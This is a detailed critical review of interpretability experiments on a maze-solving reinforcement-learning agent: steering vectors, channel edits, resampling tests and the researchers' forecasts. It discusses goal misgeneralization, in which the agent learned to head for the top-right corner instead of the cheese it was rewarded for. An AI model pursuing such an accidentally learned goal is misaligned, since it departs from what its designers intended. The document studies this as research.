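Grietzer's account is weakest in explaining why adding the vector has no effect. It assumes that the cheese signal is already as strong as it can usefully be, which the team did not test with the cheese vector. Turner's follow-up post still lists the failure among the things he could not explain. He also reports that subtracting the vector works on the other networks in the series that go out of their way for cheese, and that adding it to one of them, the 6×6 network, increases cheese-seeking in seed 0. The 5×5 and 6×6 networks otherwise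 respond very similarly to the edit. If addition fails in the 5×5 network because the signal cannot usefully be stronger, something must differ in the 6×6 network, and nobody has identified what.

### Seed 12 and seed 7

If subtracting the cheese vector only hides the cheese, an edited mouse in a maze with cheese should behave exactly like an unedited mouse in the same maze without it. The team drew the vector fields for both conditions and subtracted one from the other. In seeds 12 and 0, the difference is zero at almost every square, so subtracting the vector has the same effect there as removing the cheese.

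In seed 7 the two vector fields differ. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese describes much, but not all, of what the vector does. The March post is less consistent. To explain why the edit is not trivial, the team first write that it does not make the mouse act as if it could not see the cheese. Later they show seeds 0 and 12 and write that it often does.

The mismatch in seed 7 may be due to the maze's size, which is only 5×5. The mouse and the cheese can be at most four squares apart in each direction, or fewer than three channel positions, so about half or more of the activations that the cheese can affect also depend on where the mouse is. The cheese's effect on activations when the mouse is at the start therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect when the mouse is elsewhere, and the subtraction leaves an error. If this explanation is right, seed 7 is no evidence that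 the vector contains something besides the cheese's location, such as a motive, and mismatches should be most common in small mazes and near the cheese. Mini and colleagues report only that mismatches occur in "a few mazes" and don't break them down by size.

The comparison would also be more useful with numbers for all 100 mazes. The median of 0.03 has no baseline, because the team give no corresponding figure for the same mazes with the cheese erased from the image. If erasing the cheese also gave about 0.03, the edit would be equivalent to making the mouse blind to the cheese at the decision square. If it gave 0.2, the edit would be doing more than that, by driving the mouse away from the cheese. The unedited network can process an image without cheese, so getting this figure would take one extra forward pass per maze.

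### Perception and goals

A reader of the March post was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector simply stops the agent from seeing the cheese, and expected the subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. The reader argued that at the pixel level, the vector is just the picture of the cheese, so subtracting it removes the cheese from the image. Nobody would take this as a discovery about the agent's goals. The subtraction should have the same effect in the next layers as long as they are mostly decoding the image. The reader added that the layer where it stops working should be where the agent has started to plan its moves.

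The objection is strong because it matches the team's own best explanation. If the edit works by hiding the cheese, it doesn't show how the network weighs cheese against other destinations, or whether anything inside the network counts as a goal. The behaviour that remains doesn't reveal the network's internals either, since anyone could observe it by removing the cheese from the maze. Mini and colleagues compare the result to earlier work in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues used small edits to blind an agent in the game CoinRun to objects on the screen. They describe their own contribution as designing the edit by hand, whereas Hilton's group found theirs through optimization.

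Another reader raised the same issue about a later edit, asking why the team described a signal for the cheese's location as part of a motivation when it might only be a belief. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivational, and that a signal that leads the mouse to the cheese is one of them. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes the claim much weaker, because painting over the cheese in the image would then also interfere with the agent's motivation. Learning something about goals that a change to the image could not reveal would require an edit that leaves the cheese signal intact and changes what the network does with it.

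The distinction matters for the team's larger hope for the result, which the March post calls the "algebraic value-editing conjecture". It proposes that simple vectors of this kind can deeply change safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. For a language model, one would record activations on prompts that lead to nice replies and on prompts that lead to not-nice ones, take the difference as a "niceness vector", and add it to the model's activations later. Turner explains the idea with a person watching television at home, once with the smell of a donut in the room and once without. If one could record the difference in brain activity and add it while the person is at work, the person might want to eat more donuts.

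The maze results do not quite match this analogy. Subtracting the cheese vector is like removing the smell of a donut that is already in the room, which may leave the person's appetite for donuts unchanged. Adding it is like strengthening the smell for someone who has already noticed it. The conjecture might still be right about language models, where the contrasted prompts can differ in more than the presence of an object, but the cheese vector is weak evidence for its claim about values. The team allowed for this in the same post, writing that the method might be mostly "a neat trick" that works when some obvious feature affects decisions.

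### What the team needed to know

The team could build the contrast pair without knowing where the cheese had been during training. They did need to know that cheese matters to the agent, which they knew from the reward. Neither the two images nor the formula refers to the top-right corner, so someone who had never heard of it could have computed the same 32,768 numbers.

The team used the corner only in the measurement, to define the decision square and to label the branch that the edited mouse takes "top-right". The vector fields show the mouse turning away from the cheese without using the corner as a reference point. The team could still have found the effect without it, but they would have needed another way to summarize the effect across 100 mazes, such as the probability of eventually reaching the cheese.

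The team chose the layer by judgement. Turner writes in a footnote that they subtracted the vector at every available layer and chose the one that "seemed interesting". The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is too consistent across mazes to be a chance result of this choice, but the choice limits what we can conclude from the location of the effect. The edit works about halfway through the network partly because the team chose to show it there, and they do not define what made a layer interesting. People who expect to find a separate cheese-seeking influence may be most interested in a layer where the mouse stops seeking cheese and otherwise behaves normally.

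The team could have used the same trials to address the reader's objection by recording, at each layer, how closely the edited mouse matches a mouse in a maze without cheese. If the match were close in the early layers and then declined sharply, the decline would have suggested where the network goes from only detecting the cheese to combining its location with the mouse's position and the corridors.

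The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried, which also lessens the concern that they searched through many contrast pairs and reported the one that worked. Later that January, Turner looked for vectors for other features of the maze and found none. Cheese was the easiest feature to start with because it is a single object that one can remove without changing anything else in the picture.

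## The eleven channels that track the cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector changes many channels at once, so it doesn't show which of them lead the mouse to the cheese. To look more closely, Turner's teammate Mini wrote a graphical maze editor, and Turner wrote a display of the network's activations that updates whenever someone changes the maze. With both tools, a researcher can move the cheese and see which activations move with it.

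### Channel 55

Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changes. In the March post, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues credit him with finding channel 55 of 128. This channel has positive values at the cheese, normally around 0.6, and negative values elsewhere, usually around −0.2. If the cheese moves left, the positive patch moves left too.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's behavior, because later layers may not use it. Grietzer therefore tried zero-ablation, which sets every activation in a channel to zero during the forward pass and lets the remaining layers compute the move as usual. If those layers rely on the channel for something, the mouse should get worse at it. He zeroed channel 55 and examined the vector fields for dozens of mazes. The pull toward the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other change.

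He judged this by eye, and the team give no figure for it. But removing the whole channel left most of the cheese-seeking intact, so the network must also encode the cheese's position elsewhere.

Grietzer and Turner then went through all 128 channels and picked out eleven whose positive activations visibly follow the cheese: numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They set no numerical threshold, but they could have measured how far each channel's highest activation lies from the cheese over a few thousand mazes. Ranking all 128 channels by that distance would have shown whether there is a clear gap between the eleven and the rest or whether the cut-off was subjective.

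In the paper, Mini and colleagues conclude from the count of eleven that the network represents its goal redundantly. The zero-ablation is better evidence, because a count of similar-looking channels doesn't show that later layers use more than one of them.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. He tried it at once and, according to the March post, failed to write down a prediction first.

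To make the edit, the researchers choose a target square and scale the 25×25 game grid down to the channel's 16×16 positions to find the matching activation. At every step, they set that activation to +5.5 and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. The mouse often heads for the target instead of the real cheese. The researchers call this retargeting. They change only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but 5.5 is about nine times the value that channel 55 normally has at the cheese. They chose this strength by hand after trying a range of values in seed 0.

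The edit could easily have failed. For example, the network might have used the cheese as a clue to where the top right is, which would have been sensible in training. The team point out that if channel 55 then indicated cheese on the left while channel 88 indicated it on the right, the conflict could have ruined the mouse's navigation. The edited mouse still finds its way through the maze.

Retargeting doesn't always work. In seed 0 it is reliable in the top half of the maze and less so in the bottom half. The March post also shows the first three mazes of a random draw, to avoid cherry-picking, and in one of them the investigators could not steer the mouse. Retargeting also depends on the channel. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner.

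One reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes. Turner guessed that changing about eleven activations would work about 50% of the time for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but said he had not calculated the rates.

### Normalized path probability

For the paper, the team measured retargeting by how readily the mouse takes the direct path to a target. The obvious measure is the probability that it makes every move on that path, but this shrinks with each extra step, so distant squares would score badly even if the mouse were equally inclined toward them. Mini and colleagues correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities. If the shortest path from the start s₀ to the target sₜ takes t moves a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, the normalized path probability is

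P_path(sₜ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a when the mouse is on square s.

Suppose a target is three steps away and the network gives the three correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of making all three in a row is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The target's score is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. A path of thirty steps with a probability of 0.6 at each step would score the same.

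The researchers removed the cheese from each maze to reduce variance, then targeted every open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0.

These scores are average probabilities per step, not success rates. On a ten-step path with a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would make all ten moves without a pause or detour only 1.3% of the time. With 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, so the gain from using all eleven channels is larger than it appears from the averages. The scores also don't account for the mouse reaching the target after a pause or a wrong turn. Since these mazes had no cheese, the scores don't measure how well an edit competes with real cheese.

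The team used a weaker edit on each channel when more channels carried the false position, which suggests that the channels' effects add together. The strength was 5.5 for one channel, 2.3 each for the seven they call "effective", and 1.0 each for all eleven. The seven-channel edit also falls between the other two in how well it steers the mouse.

### Targets far from the usual route

The unedited mouse tends to follow the path from its starting square to the top-right corner, and the edits work best near that path. For the seven-channel edit, Mini and colleagues measured how many steps each target square was from the path in the first 100 mazes. The average score falls from about 0.9 for squares on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, then levels off at around 0.2, which is what a mouse choosing among its five options at random would score.

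The high scores near the path partly reflect where the mouse would have gone anyway. To account for this, the team divided each target's score after the edit by its score without the edit. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes even remote squares easier to reach. The unedited mouse avoids many of these squares, so a score near 0.2 can still be an improvement.

The paper's average retargeting scores also fall as mazes grow, probably in large part because larger mazes have more squares far from the path to the corner. In the March post, the team had suggested, based on one example, that larger mazes allow more retargeting.

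### Real cheese works better

Mini and colleagues also placed real cheese on each target square and left the network unedited. This drew the mouse more strongly than any of their edits. They reason that if the eleven channels carried all of the network's information about the cheese, editing them should probably work as well as moving the cheese. They conclude that the network contains other cheese-seeking circuits that they had not found.

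Their conclusion is plausible, but the edits are crude. Real cheese produces a patch of activations with a particular shape and strength in each channel, while the edit inserts a single spike. The channel's grid is also coarser than the maze's, so neighbouring targets can share an activation, and the edit cannot distinguish between them. The edits might therefore do worse than real cheese even if the team had found every relevant channel. A fairer test would be to give the eleven channels the full pattern that real cheese produces at the target, then compare the mouse's behaviour with its response to real cheese there.

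### Resampling from another maze

The team copied such patterns to test what information the channels carry. They adapted the method from causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. If part of a network matters only because of one feature of the input, changing everything else about the input to that part should not change the network's behaviour.

In the maze, the procedure works as follows.

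1. Pick a maze to test and a second, donor maze.
2. Run the network on the donor maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the test maze, but replace its eleven channels with the stored ones.
4. Let the later layers compute the move from this mixture, and repeat for every position of the mouse.

If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if the walls are very different. Using activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other location.

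The pictures in the paper broadly fit this prediction. When the donor's cheese is near the training region, the mouse heads for that place in the test maze. When the donor's cheese is in the bottom right, the mouse usually goes to the top right corner instead. This second result may still fit the prediction, because the mouse often doesn't go to real cheese that is far from that corner. It suggests that the network treats the copied position much like a real one.

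Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that resampling changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the donor maze had cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when it had cheese in the same place. With this many mazes, chance cannot explain the gap. The channels carry information about where the cheese is, and the mouse's choice depends on that information.

The 40% is harder to judge because moving the real cheese wouldn't change the most likely move in every maze either. The mouse may already favour the corner branch, or the new position may lie along the same branch as the old one. The team could have moved the real cheese to the donor's position and counted the changes. If that also gave about 40%, the eleven channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence at the decision square. If it gave 80%, they would account for perhaps half.

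### The weaker result

For their other test, the team averaged the change in the move probabilities over every open square of the first 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels picked at random from the remaining 117. Cheese was the only source of reward in training, so they thought it possible that most of the 128 channels would depend on its position. The March post also compares channel 55 with channel 52, which was picked at random.

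| Channels replaced | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The position of the donor's cheese made a clear difference for the cheese-tracking channels and almost none for the others. But Turner thought the result was weaker than it should have been. If the eleven channels affected the agent only by tracking the cheese's position, the 0.88% change should have been close to zero. It was 70% as large as the change from donors with cheese elsewhere, and larger than the change from replacing random channels, about which the team had made no claim.

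Mini and colleagues suspect that they picked unusually influential channels. As evidence, they note that replacing channel 55 changes the mouse's behaviour three to five times as much as replacing channel 52. Selecting channels by eye could well favour influential ones, because large, sharp activations are the easiest to notice and are also likely to have the most effect on later layers. However, comparing one pair of channels is weak evidence for a claim about eleven.

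This explanation also covers only part of the problem. It can account for why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, because replacing influential channels disturbs the network more, but not for why a donor with cheese in the same place disturbs the network at all. If a channel carried only the cheese's position, the replacement would leave its relevant content the same, however influential the channel was. The eleven channels must therefore carry something else that affects the mouse, as Mini and colleagues accept when they discuss the 11%.

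The team's other explanation is that the measure, an average over all squares, treats many tiny changes the same as a few large changes at important places. Most squares lie in corridors or dead ends, where the position of the cheese hardly affects the best move. The cheese's position matters most at the decision square, where the contrast was much greater, at 40% against 11%. The reader who suggested calculating where the mouse ends up meant it to fix this weakness, because squares the mouse seldom visits would then count for little.

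### What else the channels might carry

The eleven channels also contain many negative values with no obvious pattern, which the team guessed were noise. The next block of the network starts with a ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so the negative values cannot affect the calculation inside that block. They can still reach later layers, because the network adds the block's original input to its output.

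To test the guess, the researchers replaced all of channel 55's values with −0.2, except for a peak of 5.6 at the target. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before, so retargeting does not require the detailed pattern of negative values. The main side effect was that the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less, presumably because the edit had removed the positive values there.

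The team also cite the resampling results as evidence that the negative values hardly matter. This is less convincing, because resampling also replaced the negative values, and it did change the mouse's behaviour even when the donors had cheese in the same place. The change could have other causes, since the shape of the positive patch may depend on the walls around the cheese, and the channels may carry some information about the mouse. Any information about the mouse would have been out of date, because the researchers used one stored set of donor activations for every position of the mouse in the test maze. Resampling only the negative values, or only the patch around the cheese, would help to separate these possibilities.

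### A goal or a belief about the cheese

The reader who asked whether the team had found a motivation or only a belief was thinking of channel 55. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where it is, as it changes channel 55, but should not change the agent's desire for cheese, if it has one.

Grietzer's answer was that several channels encode the position of the cheese, but each seems to start its own computation, which encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He therefore did not see the channels as copies of one general record of where the cheese is. Editing channels 42 and 55 has different effects, which supports his view. Mini also analyzed the two channels using integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output. The results indicated that later layers use the two channels differently,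 which supports his view as well.

Turner defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some portion of the maze, where that portion tracks the cheese's location when cheese is present. Under this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation.

The reader agreed with Turner that motivations must reduce to simple parts, but thought that in a more capable agent with complicated plans, no reliable rule would connect an edited belief to a broad kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The reader wanted to reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that would allow that sort of control. Turner agreed about the practical limits. He didn't expect anyone to steer an advanced AI by retargeting it this way, and said he was more interested in how training builds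 motivations.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about words than about the maze agent. One description is that editing channel 55 changes where the agent thinks the cheese is, and the other is that the edit redirects its pursuit. Both sides expected the edit to send the mouse to a new place, so retargeting cannot show which description is right. Grietzer's evidence is more relevant but not decisive, because channels that represent the cheese in different parts of the maze could also have different effects when edited.

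This agent is also a poor subject for distinguishing belief from motivation because it was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. If a network had learned to approach the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others, and the same channels marked its position in both, it would be natural to call those channels a belief and look for the motivation elsewhere. One could still check in the existing network whether an artificial peak in channel 55 raises the estimate of future reward as real cheese does. If it does, the network uses the channel for more than choosing moves, which would favour calling it a belief.

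### What the search could find

The investigators used their knowledge of the reward at every stage of this search. Grietzer started from channels that change when the cheese disappears, and he and Turner then kept those whose positive values move when the cheese moves. A channel that marked the top-right corner, a dead end or a fork would have failed both tests, however strongly it influenced the mouse. The corner is especially easy to miss because it stays still while the cheese moves around the maze. The team found eleven channels for the cheese and none for the corner because of what they looked for, so the result is not evidence that the network represents the two differently.

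The researchers could use the retargeting edit to search for channels without starting from the cheese. They could insert a large value at each position of each of the 128 channels and record how the mouse's path changes. This would identify channels by how strongly they steer the mouse, whatever feature of the maze they track.

Knowing about the reward did not guarantee the result. The network could have spread the cheese's position across all 128 channels in a form nobody could see by eye, or it could have left the visible channels unused. The edits and resampling tests could have revealed either case. The team also did not need to know about the corner to build the edits. They used that knowledge only to describe which targets are hard to reach, and they could have described the same pattern by each target's distance from the unedited mouse's usual route.

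Shard theory had more influence on how the team interpreted the channels. They call the channels "subshards", meaning the smaller parts that make up a goal in the theory. Channels 55 and 42 fit this description, but a researcher who had never heard of shards could also have expected channels like these, because neural networks commonly spread information about an important object over several channels, and later layers need not use them all in the same way.

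## The top-right vector

For some weeks the cheese vector was the only steering vector the team had. Turner recalls in *Maze solving agents* that he looked for vectors for other features of the maze in January 2023 and found none. Lisa Thiergart, who helped organize the project, had independently analyzed the agent's pull toward the top right and also searched for a vector that would control it, apparently without success.

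The search resumed because a colleague challenged Turner's claim that the method would work in language models, objecting that a method so general ought to yield more than one vector in the maze agent. Turner agreed, and decided that he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second vector within a day. He thought for five minutes and sketched an idea that he gave a 30% chance of working, and it worked on the first try.

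The idea rested on Peli Grietzer's observation that the agent heads for the top right more strongly when the top-right-most square it can reach is closer to the picture's top-right corner. Two mazes that differ only in how close that square is to the corner should therefore produce activations that differ in something relevant to this tendency.

No other step in the investigation relied so directly on knowing about the corner. The team needed to know only about the reward to build the cheese vector. But Grietzer's observation is about corner-seeking itself, and Thiergart was looking for a top-right vector before anyone knew that one existed. An analyst who had never heard of the habit would have had no reason to start with this corner rather than change walls elsewhere in the maze. The team report no vectors made by opening corridors toward the top left or the bottom right, so it is hard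 to tell whether this corner is special or whether any newly opened corridor would attract the mouse.

### The contrast pair

The pair consists of an ordinary maze and a copy with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right square. In both, the mouse is at its starting place and the cheese is in the same position. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, the generator always leaves a maze's own top-right square open. The extra corridor must therefore run out of the maze into the solid wall that pads smaller mazes. A full 25×25 maze seems to leave no room for one, although Mini and colleagues write that the operation works for any maze. Turner adds that the mouse must be able to reach the new square, so opening an isolated square in the corner is not enough.

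If m′ is the maze with the extra corridor, the top-right vector is

Activ_top-right(m, x_cheese) = Activ(m′, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start).

The team compute it at the same layer as the cheese vector and add α times the result at every step.

The main text of the paper has a different formula:

Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m′, ∅, x_start).

Here the original maze comes first, and the second picture has no cheese. In the appendix, Mini and colleagues put the modified maze first, as Turner does. The paper's own results show that the order in the main text is a slip. Adding and subtracting Activ(m, ∅, x_start) splits that formula into two parts:

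[Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, ∅, x_start)] − [Activ(m′, ∅, x_start) − Activ(m, ∅, x_start)].

The first bracket is the cheese vector, and the second is a top-right vector computed without cheese. Adding the whole expression would add the cheese vector and subtract the top-right vector, and the team found that neither operation has much effect.

The missing cheese would be a more serious error if the code omitted it too, as the printed formula does. With the order corrected, the vector would hide the cheese as well as open the corridor, and hiding the cheese is enough to send the mouse down the corner branch. Turner states that the cheese is the same in both pictures, so the omission is probably a misprint too.

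### Adding the vector

In seed 0, the unedited mouse stops in a dead end on the right. With the vector added at α = 1, it goes on to the top-right corner, and most of the change in the vector field is in the upper right quarter of the maze. Hiding the cheese only sends the mouse to the right-hand side. The vector also turns the mouse away from its dead end in seed 22, and in seed 2 it makes the mouse much more likely to reach the corner.

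Mini and colleagues tested the vector in 100 mazes and found that adding it strongly increased the probability of stepping toward the corner at the decision square. They plot the result but give no median. As with the cheese vector, this measures only the first step, so the examples are better evidence that the mouse reaches the corner.

The vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes, and in seed 1 it has none. Turner writes that he doesn't know why. Seed 1 is a 3×3 maze, and the generator's rules give a maze of that size seven open squares and at most one fork, so there is little for an edit to change. Also, the training region completely covers mazes of up to 5×5 squares, so training gave the network no reason to prefer the corner in them.

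Turner also varied the strength of the edit in seed 0.

| α | Effect in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more upward moves in the right-most column |
| 20 | Moves down or left become much more likely everywhere |

Turner concludes that the amount of attraction can be chosen by adding half the vector for a little and one or two times the vector for more. The results in seed 0 support this only up to about α = 1, after which the effect mostly levels off. The policy clearly breaks down at α = 20. Turner says it also breaks down at 10, but elsewhere in the post he is surprised that it still behaves roughly reasonably at that strength.

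### Subtracting the vector

Subtracting the vector had almost no effect in seeds 0 and 2, and it did not make the mouse less likely to step toward the corner in the 100 mazes. This puzzled Turner, who pointed out that adding the cheese vector fails in the same way.

Some algebra makes both failures less strange. Let A be the activations for the original maze and A′ those for the maze with the extra corridor, with the mouse at the start in both. Adding the top-right vector gives

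A + (A′ − A) = A′,

which is what the network would compute for a picture that really had the corridor. Subtracting it gives

A − (A′ − A) = 2A − A′,

which need not match any picture. The cheese vector behaves alike, since subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it pushes the activations past the values for a maze that already has cheese. In both cases, the edit that works is the one that imitates a real change to the picture.

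A reader of Turner's post made a similar suggestion without the algebra, proposing that adding the vector creates the illusion of a path, whereas subtracting it removes a path that was not there. Another reader pointed out that lowering an activation already below zero makes no difference after a ReLU. But overshooting can still have an effect, as it did when Turner added the cheese vector to the 6×6 network.

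A fairer test of subtraction would use a maze where the extra corridor is open. Subtracting the vector there gives A′ − (A′ − A) = A, so at the starting square the mouse must behave as if the corridor were closed. Given Grietzer's observation, its pull toward the corner should then be weaker. Neither Turner's post nor the paper mentions this test.

### Transfer to other mazes

The vector from seed 0 also draws the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, it makes the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. The vector from seed 1, a tiny maze, draws the mouse to the middle of the much larger seed 60. Turner was surprised that the vector transfers between mazes at all, because he had thought any signal for wanting the top right might be entangled with information about the walls.

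The cheese vector also transfers between mazes if the cheese is in nearly the same place in both pictures, and the same may be true of the top-right vector. Like the cheese vector, it is zero far from the change in the picture, so it contains no information about the walls there. Mazes of similar size have their top-right corners in similar places in the picture. But a 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the padding, so its top-right corner is close to where the centre of a large maze would be. At least part of seed 1's vector must therefore act near the centre of seed 60, where the mouse goes. If the vector represented a general desire for the top right, its effect would not depend on the size of the maze it came from.

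Seed 28 fits this account less well, because the vector seems to change the mouse's preferred direction rather than its destination. Mini and colleagues write that the vector often transfers, but they give no success rate, and a few examples cannot show which pattern is typical.

### Combining the two vectors

When the team subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive and calls the result "stunning". Mini and colleagues were also surprised that the vectors did not interfere, though they qualify this with "sometimes" in their appendix heading.

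One of Turner's readers turned additivity into a formula. Let x be the activations at the edited layer, c the cheese vector, v the top-right vector and f the calculation in the next few layers. The combined effect is

Δ(s, t) = f(x + s·c + t·v) − f(x),

and the effects are additive if

Δ(s, t) = Δ(s, 0) + Δ(0, t).

The reader took Turner to be claiming that this holds approximately when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large. Turner's evidence is a set of vector fields that he compared by eye. Additivity cannot hold exactly for the move probabilities, because if each edit alone raised the probability of the corner branch from 0.3 to 0.9, the two together would have to raise it to 1.5.

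The combination is less surprising if both vectors imitate changes to the picture. When the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mostly change different activations. The result should be close to what the network computes for a picture of a maze with no cheese and an open corridor, which it could handle without any edit. Cheese near the corner would be a harder test, because the two vectors would change many of the same activations.

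### A goal or an open path

Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks how much "priority" to give to reaching the top-right corner, and that the vector increases this priority. In a footnote, Turner allows that it may be wrong to say the vector makes the network "want" the corner more. He keeps the word for now, but by "wants X" he means only that something in the network steers the agent toward X in some contexts.

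A reader offered a rival explanation, in which the vector changes the agent's perception of the maze and leaves its values alone. Suppose that the agent's utility is

x + y + 10 · [found cheese],

where x and y are the mouse's coordinates and the last term adds 10 at the cheese. The reader said that this was probably much too simple, but it illustrates the point. In a 15×15 maze in the middle of the 25×25 grid, counting from zero, the top-right square is at (19, 19) and is worth 38. Cheese at (19, 11) is worth 19 + 11 + 10 = 40, so the agent prefers the cheese. If a corridor now seems to lead to (24, 24), which is worth 48, the agent prefers the corner. Its utility function is the same as before, and only the set of squares that it takes to be reachable has changed.

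Another reader thought that the network probably uses path information to compute some sort of "top-right affinity". If the team had edited this affinity directly, subtracting the vector should have weakened the pull even in a maze with no open path. Subtraction fails, which suggests that the edited layer is closer to the path information. The reader proposed trying the edit at a later layer, where the affinity might be easier to reach. Turner replied that he had compared all the layers for the cheese vector and, as far as he remembered, only the current one gave good results. He does not report such a comparison for the top-right vector.

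The evidence so far suggests that the vector contains information about the corridor. That information must be local, because no activation at this layer depends on both the bottom left and the top right of a large maze. The vector therefore cannot encode that a complete route leads from the mouse to the corner. At most, it encodes that some squares near the corner are open and connected to one another.

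One could test this by comparing the edited agent in the original maze with the unedited agent in the maze that has the extra corridor. If the two vector fields matched, the edit would have the same effect as adding the corridor. The algebra guarantees a match only at the starting square, and in seed 0 most of the effect occurs near the corner, where the mouse's own influence on the activations may overlap with the corridor's. The team made the equivalent comparison for the cheese vector but reported none for the top-right vector. One could also check the edited agent's move probabilities at the maze's own top-right square. An agent that responds to an illusory corridor should keep trying to move into the wall where that corridor would begin.

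The training setup may explain why such a corridor would attract the mouse. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so a reachable square close to the picture's top-right corner is a sign of a large maze. The training region covers a smaller share of a larger maze, which made heading for the top right more useful there, and the network may have learned to do so more strongly when the maze looks large. If so, the vector supplies a cue that activates a habit stored elsewhere in the network. Shard theory would predict this kind of dependence on context, but so would a single rule that takes the size of the maze into account.

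### No identified circuit for the corner

In their abstract, Mini and colleagues claim to have found circuits for only one of the network's goals, the cheese. Although they knew about the corner goal from the start, they have only the behavioural statistics and the top-right vector for it, with no counterpart to the eleven cheese-tracking channels. With the two vectors, they can suppress cheese-seeking, which the training was meant to instil, and strengthen corner-seeking, which it instilled by accident, but they cannot do the reverse.

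The search for cheese-tracking channels could not have found corner channels, so they may still exist. Someone could look for them by ranking the channels by how much the top-right vector changes them, then setting each to zero and checking whether the pull toward the corner weakens. A reader also suggested looking for activations that correlate with the distance to the top-right-most reachable square, which would take little work. Turner's post and the paper report neither search.

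There may also be no such channels. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so the network has to find it in each picture. But the corner is always up and to the right of the start, so the network's fixed parameters could produce a general preference for those directions without any activation that marks the corner.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives some reason to doubt that the two goals have separate machinery throughout the network. Its author found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions of movement, including channel 121 for up and channel 73 for right. The author looked at decision squares where channel 73 was highly active. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to the right led to the cheese in 98% of cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, that path led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 67%,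 and the mouse still nearly always went right. The network uses the same channel to reach either destination, and the author leaves open why the channel becomes active for the path to the corner.

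## Predictions written down before the results

The team wrote down many forecasts during the project, with each member keeping their own. One was the 30% chance that Turner gave the top-right vector. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explained that they wanted to reduce "self-delusion from hindsight bias" and to notice which results had really surprised them.

After the team finished the first phase of experiments, he asked readers to forecast the results too, before he published any. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first hunches. He argued that readers are seldom surprised when a paper's method works, because researchers are less likely to share failures, and he wanted people to answer without assuming success. But he already knew the results when he made this promise, so it was easy to make if they were good.

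### Turner's forecasts

All the numerical forecasts the team published are Turner's. In the March post, Mini and colleagues list three that he made early in the project about edits like the cheese vector. He gave a 50% chance that such edits would work on agents that play Atari games, 70% that they would do at least as well as a more elaborate edit from earlier work, and 60% that they could change a language model's values without retraining. On 4 March he lowered the last figure to 35% because other vectors had failed in the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65%, citing further results and related work.

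Turner later returned to the discussion of the March post to claim credit for his 60% forecast, citing "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's language model whose activations the company had altered so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He recalled having seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes when he made the forecast. Simple edits do steer language models, so the forecast was broadly right, but it is less clear that an obsession with a bridge counts as a change of values. Turner also words the forecast differently in his post on the top-right vector, where it concerns "decision-making influences", such as a tendency to be nice, so at least one of the two versions is not a verbatim copy of what he wrote down.

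How much credit a correct 60% prediction deserves depends on what other people expected. On a logarithmic score, it beats a coin toss by only log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits. But Turner was comparing himself with colleagues, at least one of whom doubted the method. The team didn't publish a probability from that colleague, but if it had been 10%, Turner would have scored better by log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 2.6 bits.

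The team did not write down a prediction about retargeting the mouse through channel 55, which is unfortunate because most people would want to check that result for hindsight bias.

### What readers expected

Readers' answers partly fill this gap. For each of the main questions, the table lists the readers' probabilities in ascending order. Not everyone answered every question, and one reader had already talked to the team about the results.

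| Question | Readers' answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team conclude that one sub-policy roughly pursues cheese and another the corner? | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85%, one refusal | Yes, though they think the goals are richer than these two |
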